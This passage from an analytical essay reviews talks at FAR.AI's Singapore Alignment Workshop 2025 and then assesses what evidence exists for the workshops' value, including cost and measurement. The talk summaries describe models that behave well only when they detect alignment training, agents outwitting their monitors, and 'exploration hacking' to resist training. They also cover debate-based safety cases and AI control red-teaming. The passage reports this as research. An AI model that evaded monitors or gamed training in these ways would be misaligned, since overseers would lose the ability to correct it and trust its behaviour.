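Better training objectives may not be enough if a model can tell when it is being trained or tested. In slides that Brown presented, McAleer argues that alignment methods must improve with computing power, as models do. A little alignment training at the end could teach a capable model to behave well only on exercises that look like alignment training. Evans's models with a trigger did behave differently depending on the prompt, although the researchers had trained them to do so.

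McAleer also expects capable agents to outsmart the smaller, more trustworthy models that monitor them. Brown disagreed, arguing that spotting bad behaviour is easier than carrying it out undetected. Bengio's keynote was closer to McAleer's view. McAleer and Brown were relying on judgment, since neither presented a measurement of how much weaker than the agent a monitor can be and still work.

McAleer proposed three lines of work:

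1. Train a grader against an opponent. One model looks for ways to cheat that the grader will miss, and the grader learns to catch them. This works only where the developer knows the right answer, and the grader's skill may not carry over to other tasks.
2. Build scalable oversight into reinforcement learning. This means methods such as debate that help people supervise tasks for which nobody has the right answer.
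3. Create misaligned models on purpose and study them, to learn whether the trouble comes from flawed rewards, from long tasks with a goal, or from something else.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team is working on the second of these problems. Pfau said that developers now train models on tasks where they can check the answers, then use them on tasks where they can't and hope this works. His team starts from the safety case it wants and works backwards to the research needed to complete it.

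His example was debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers to help a human judge. To show that a model trained this way is safe, researchers would have to establish several separate claims.

The first is that honesty is the winning strategy, meaning that the debaters should be honest at every equilibrium of the game, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater may give an argument so complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind was leading work on new rules that change which side has to break a claim into smaller ones.

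Researchers also have to show that training has reached such an equilibrium. A model might avoid trying certain behaviour during training so that training can't change it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Pfau suggested checking whether the model's performance stays the same after small changes to its weights, or searching its internals for inputs on which it would behave badly. He said the field was still far from having the theory for this.

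Finally, the model has to be safe over many uses. Even if each of its answers is reasonable, together they could steer researchers away from a promising idea. Developers might prevent this by training the model so that its choices among equally good answers pass a set of tests for randomness.

Splitting up the problem lets mathematicians and experimenters work on different parts at the same time. But the safety case needs all the claims to hold, so success with the rules of debate would be of little use without progress on exploration hacking. Pfau invited researchers to apply to the institute for funding to work on alignment, control and safeguards.

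He also mentioned a draft safety case, probably the one Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published the next month as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Specialists in other safety-critical fields have been making safety cases for much longer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on their methods and finds significant limitations in the alignment field's safety cases.

Martín Soto spoke about AI control, including how red teams can test measures meant to stop a misaligned AI from doing harm.

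### The remaining lightning talks

Several speakers asked what a model should be aligned to. According to the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* recap, Furong Huang presented a way to adapt a model to a user's preferences without retraining it, and Xiaoyuan Yi presented a leaderboard that compares models' values. Kalesha Bullard discussed how groups of agents complicate alignment, which is usually considered for one system at a time. Animesh Mukherjee covered safety alignment more generally.

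Jiaming Ji's "Thinking Monitor" checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception, and Yinpeng Dong's STAIR has the model reason about safety before it answers. Huiqi Deng used game theory to explain how neural networks reach their decisions.

Adam Kalai suggested using simulated environments to test the process that aligns models, not just the finished model's answers. Pin-Yu Chen treated many safety problems as statistical hypothesis tests, so that researchers can use established methods on them. Tianwei Zhang spoke about testing models that handle images as well as text.

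## What FAR.AI's evidence shows about the workshops' value

Many of the Singapore speakers presented work they had already published, and anyone can now watch the recordings. If the workshop itself made a difference, it probably did so by affecting what attendees learned, whom they met and what they worked on afterwards. FAR.AI has published a fair amount about who attends its workshops, but very little about what they do next.

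### How a workshop could lead to new research

FAR.AI gave its reasons for running workshops at the end of 2023, in *What's New at FAR.AI*. It argued that the field was small compared with the problem and needed more people as well as more productive ones. The workshops were mainly for machine-learning researchers, who would hear about the latest work on AI safety, explore new directions for their own research, find collaborators and stay engaged with the field. That gives four steps:

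1. FAR.AI picks researchers who could contribute to alignment, and they attend.
2. They learn what others in the field are doing.
3. They meet people they might work with.
4. They start a project on alignment, or change one they already have.

A workshop adds to the field's research only if some people reach the last step who wouldn't have otherwise. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

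FAR.AI's *Events* page has a broader list of aims, including lasting connections between people from different sectors, early sharing of results, and influence on policy and research priorities. These aims are harder to check because they don't specify who should do what differently.

In 2025, FAR.AI advertised for a *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, with applications due six months after the Singapore workshop. The manager would design the "theory of change" for its major events, meaning an account of how an activity should lead to the result its organisers want. The manager would also set "attendee metrics". The advert lists these next to applications and selection, so they are probably targets for who attends, not measures of what people do later. The duties under "Post-Event Impact" are communications and reports that bring an event's results to more people, which is useful publicity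 but doesn't measure the event's effects.

The new manager's duties in the advert included refining the strategy for existing events, so FAR.AI must have had a plan in April 2025. But the listed duties didn't include following up with attendees.

### What FAR.AI publishes

For the first step, FAR.AI publishes attendance figures. They show that researchers accept its invitations, but because the workshops are invitation-based, attendance also depends on how many people FAR.AI admits. The number of applicants would be a better measure of demand.

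The workshops' growth is also hard to interpret. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, describes an "explosion of interest in alignment work" since the first workshop, held a few months after ChatGPT's release. The workshops may have contributed to that interest or grown because of it.

The programmes and recordings are evidence for the second step because they show what people could have learned, though not how much of it was new to them. For example, according to Tan, Casper had made much the same case for tampering attacks in Santa Cruz six months earlier. Anyone who attended both workshops would have learned less from the second talk, although it would have been just as useful to a newcomer in Singapore.

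The evidence about the later steps is mostly praise. The *Events* page has three undated testimonials, none of which mentions Singapore. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind calls the Alignment Workshop her go-to event in alignment. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin says that, for the time it took, it was the most productive academic event he has attended. Bengio writes that FAR.AI's conferences and community support international action on safety research.

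All three have had prominent roles in the series. Dragan sat on the programme committee for Santa Cruz and gave the first talk there, Knox was on the committee for Vienna, and Bengio has given at least three of the keynotes. That makes them the people most likely to think well of the workshops. Their opinions are still some evidence of the workshops' value, since busy senior researchers don't have to keep coming, but none of them mentions a project that began at a workshop.

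FAR.AI's own assessments are even less specific. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* ends with the claim that the workshop "fostered a stronger community committed to aligning AI with human values". The same sentence had already appeared in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, with Vienna in place of Singapore, and Tan used a slightly different version for Santa Cruz. It reads like a standard closing line, so I wouldn't treat it as a finding about the Singapore workshop.

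FAR.AI made its largest claim about the New Orleans workshop. Tan calls it a catalyst that brought alignment "into the mainstream" and cites positive feedback from attendees, but gives no figures or quotations. A meeting of 149 people is unlikely to have caused such a large change, especially a year after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation.

The later recaps no longer make this kind of claim and end with the state of the research. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* closes with unsolved problems and some techniques that might help, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* closes with the gap between AI's deployment and the rules for governing it. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's staff argue that AI safety needs measurements people can trust, but they don't offer any for the workshops.

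FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published a survey of attendees, or a follow-up on what they went on to do, for Singapore or any other workshop in the series. It may well collect such information privately, as the mention of feedback in New Orleans suggests.

### Which speakers came back

Outsiders can at least check whether the same speakers appear at several workshops. The table lists the Singapore speakers whom FAR.AI also names in its recaps of its workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, Santa Cruz, San Diego, London or Seoul.

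| Singapore speaker | Spoke earlier | Spoke later |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | New Orleans | San Diego |
| Stephen Casper | Vienna, Santa Cruz | San Diego, London, Seoul |
| Daniel Kang | Santa Cruz | San Diego |
| Owain Evans | New Orleans | – |
| Zico Kolter | New Orleans | – |
| Aditya Gopalan | Vienna | – |
| Shayne Longpre | Santa Cruz | – |
| Adam Kalai | – | San Diego |
| Johannes Heidecke | – | San Diego |
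| Noam Brown | – | Seoul |
| Alan Chan | – | Seoul |
| Yinpeng Dong | – | Seoul |

At least seven of the 30 speakers had spoken at an earlier workshop, and at least eight have spoken at a later one. The true numbers may be higher, because the table leaves out the San Francisco workshop and Tan doesn't name the 25 lightning speakers in New Orleans. People may also have attended other workshops without speaking.

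The other 18 speakers appear in none of the six recaps, so the programme wasn't limited to regular speakers. That is a good sign for a series meant to bring new people into the field. Their absence from the recaps doesn't mean they lost interest afterwards, since FAR.AI has few speaking slots and decides who gets them.

Several returning speakers presented later stages of the same work. In Santa Cruz, Longpre proposed legal protection for people who test AI systems, and then in Singapore a way for them to report flaws. In Singapore, Kang presented a benchmark for AI agents, and then in San Diego spoke about why such benchmarks are broken. Bengio spoke about Bayesian methods in New Orleans and Scientist AI in Singapore, and in San Diego added a method for marking which statements in the training data are verified facts and which are only claims.

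The series gives these researchers a regular audience, whose questions may have improved their work. But they were already committed to their subjects and would probably have continued without the workshops. Dong is a more interesting case because FAR.AI wanted to reach researchers in Asia. He spoke in Singapore and again in Seoul, where he presented a way to check an AI agent's work step by step. But both workshops took place alongside major conferences that a machine-learning researcher might attend anyway.

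### A newcomer in London

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), by a former physicist who had recently joined the field through a fellowship in Cambridge, is the most detailed public account of attending one of the workshops. It covers the London workshop of March 2026 and describes all four steps.

Applicants described their background, what they hoped to achieve at the workshop and whom they wanted to meet. FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, about four people from the writer's group. The writer thought this selectivity helped conversation, because everyone could assume that the others were worth talking to.

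The talks gave the writer a quick survey of the field, but the conversations were more valuable. The writer had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, arranged through an app that listed the attendees, and talked with others over coffee and meals. The writer was studying how to tell whether "unlearning" removes dangerous knowledge from a model or only hides it, the problem Casper's experiments addressed. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem longer than the writer had and commented on the project as if reviewing a paper. Another researcher suggested collaborating after the fellowship.

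This is good evidence that the second and third steps can work. A recording couldn't have given the writer comments on an unfinished project or an introduction to the right person. The fourth step was still only a possibility, because the collaboration hadn't begun when the account was written, in the month of the workshop. The writer had also entered the field before the workshop, so FAR.AI can't take credit for that.

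Assuming the Singapore workshop was similar to London's would be risky. It lasted one day instead of two, which left less time for conversation. People who had a dull or frustrating time at a workshop are also less likely to write about it.

### What the workshops cost

The clearest figure for a workshop's cost is the $166,500 grant that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended for the New Orleans workshop. That is about $1,117 for each of the 149 participants. The full cost may have been higher if other funders contributed or employers paid for travel, but some of the grant may have been spent on the more than 500 guests at the workshop's evening social.

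The later grants cover much more than one event. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records a two-year grant of $1.8 million, awarded in April 2024, for FAR.AI's events, outreach and other field-building. The Singapore workshop took place a year into that period, so the grant probably paid for some of it. But the same two years included four other Alignment Workshops and several meetings on narrower subjects.

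The foundation Good Ventures lists another $2.42 million over two years for FAR.AI's communications and outreach, which could include recordings and recaps. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced that several funders had committed money during 2025 for research as well as events. Without a budget that divides this money between activities, any estimate of the Singapore workshop's cost would be a guess.

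Repeated funding is some evidence that the workshops are useful. Funders may see reports that the public doesn't, and some have attended a workshop, since the San Diego programme included a panel of funders. But Open Philanthropy awarded the $1.8 million only four months after the New Orleans workshop, too soon for most new collaborations to have produced a paper, so it must have relied largely on what it expected the workshops to achieve.

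### Other possible causes

If two researchers met at the Singapore workshop and published a paper together a year later, they might easily have met without it. ICLR, the Large Model Safety Workshop and the conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, were also in Singapore that week.

With so many events in one week, the workshop's effect is hard to identify. Even the two researchers might not know which event mattered most, since one might have heard the other speak on Wednesday but not started a conversation until ICLR on Thursday.

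FAR.AI's Singapore office raises the same problem. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) announced the office, the organisation's first outside the United States, in July 2026, 15 months after the workshop. The workshop could have helped by introducing FAR.AI to local researchers and officials. But Edward Yee, FAR.AI's chief growth officer, attributed the choice to the city's technical ambition, strong institutions and commitment to responsible AI, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). FAR.AI had also worked with Singapore's media and technology regulator. These would be good reasons to open an office there even if FAR.AI had never held a workshop in the city.

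Resolution, a new organisation that works on the theory of alignment, launched at the Seoul workshop. That is a more visible result than most, but the founders must have planned the launch beforehand. The workshop gave them an audience, and perhaps their first recruits or funders.

### How much measurement would be reasonable

Organizers have decent reasons to measure a one-day workshop only lightly. A conversation may take years to affect someone's research, and by then the person may have forgotten it. Surveys take up attendees' time, and people who enjoyed an event tend to give it too much credit.

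A worthwhile effect may also be too small to detect. In a made-up example, 30 of 150 attendees start an alignment project within a year, and 25 of them would have done so anyway. The workshop would then have caused five projects, at about $34,000 each if it cost as much per person as the New Orleans grant. A funder might consider that cheap.

FAR.AI could try to detect the effect by comparing the attendees with 150 similar researchers who didn't attend, of whom about 25 would start a project. The rates would be 20% for attendees and 16.7% for the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. But the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that difference, would be about 4.5 points, so the comparison would probably not detect the effect.

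This argument is weaker for the whole series. The eight workshops have had almost 1,400 attendances. If each attendance were a different person and the comparison group were the same size, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and an effect of 3.3 points would be just detectable.

Finding a fair comparison group would be the hardest part. FAR.AI could compare attendees with applicants who narrowly missed an invitation, but it presumably invites the people it expects most from, which would make the workshops look better than they are. The application form for at least the London workshop asked people what they wanted to achieve and whom they hoped to meet, so FAR.AI could send them a short message a year later to ask whether they had done so.

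In 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, used a model to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its own field-building, including a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS. It measured the benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which weight each year of research by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, and tried to subtract research that would have happened anyway. The results of such models are rough because they depend heavily on guesses about how an event changes people's careers, but publishing those guesses lets others dispute them. FAR.AI has published nothing comparable for its workshops.

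FAR.AI could check some of the workshops' value without a survey or a model. Its job advert describes its events as feeding into its grant-making, and *FAR.AI Grant Program* explains that the program considers only researchers whom experts have nominated. Meeting one of these experts at a workshop could therefore lead to a grant. FAR.AI could count how many grantees had attended a workshop before their nomination, and ask the experts where they met the grantees they nominated. The UK AI Security Institute could run a similar check on applicants for the funding that Pfau advertised in Singapore.
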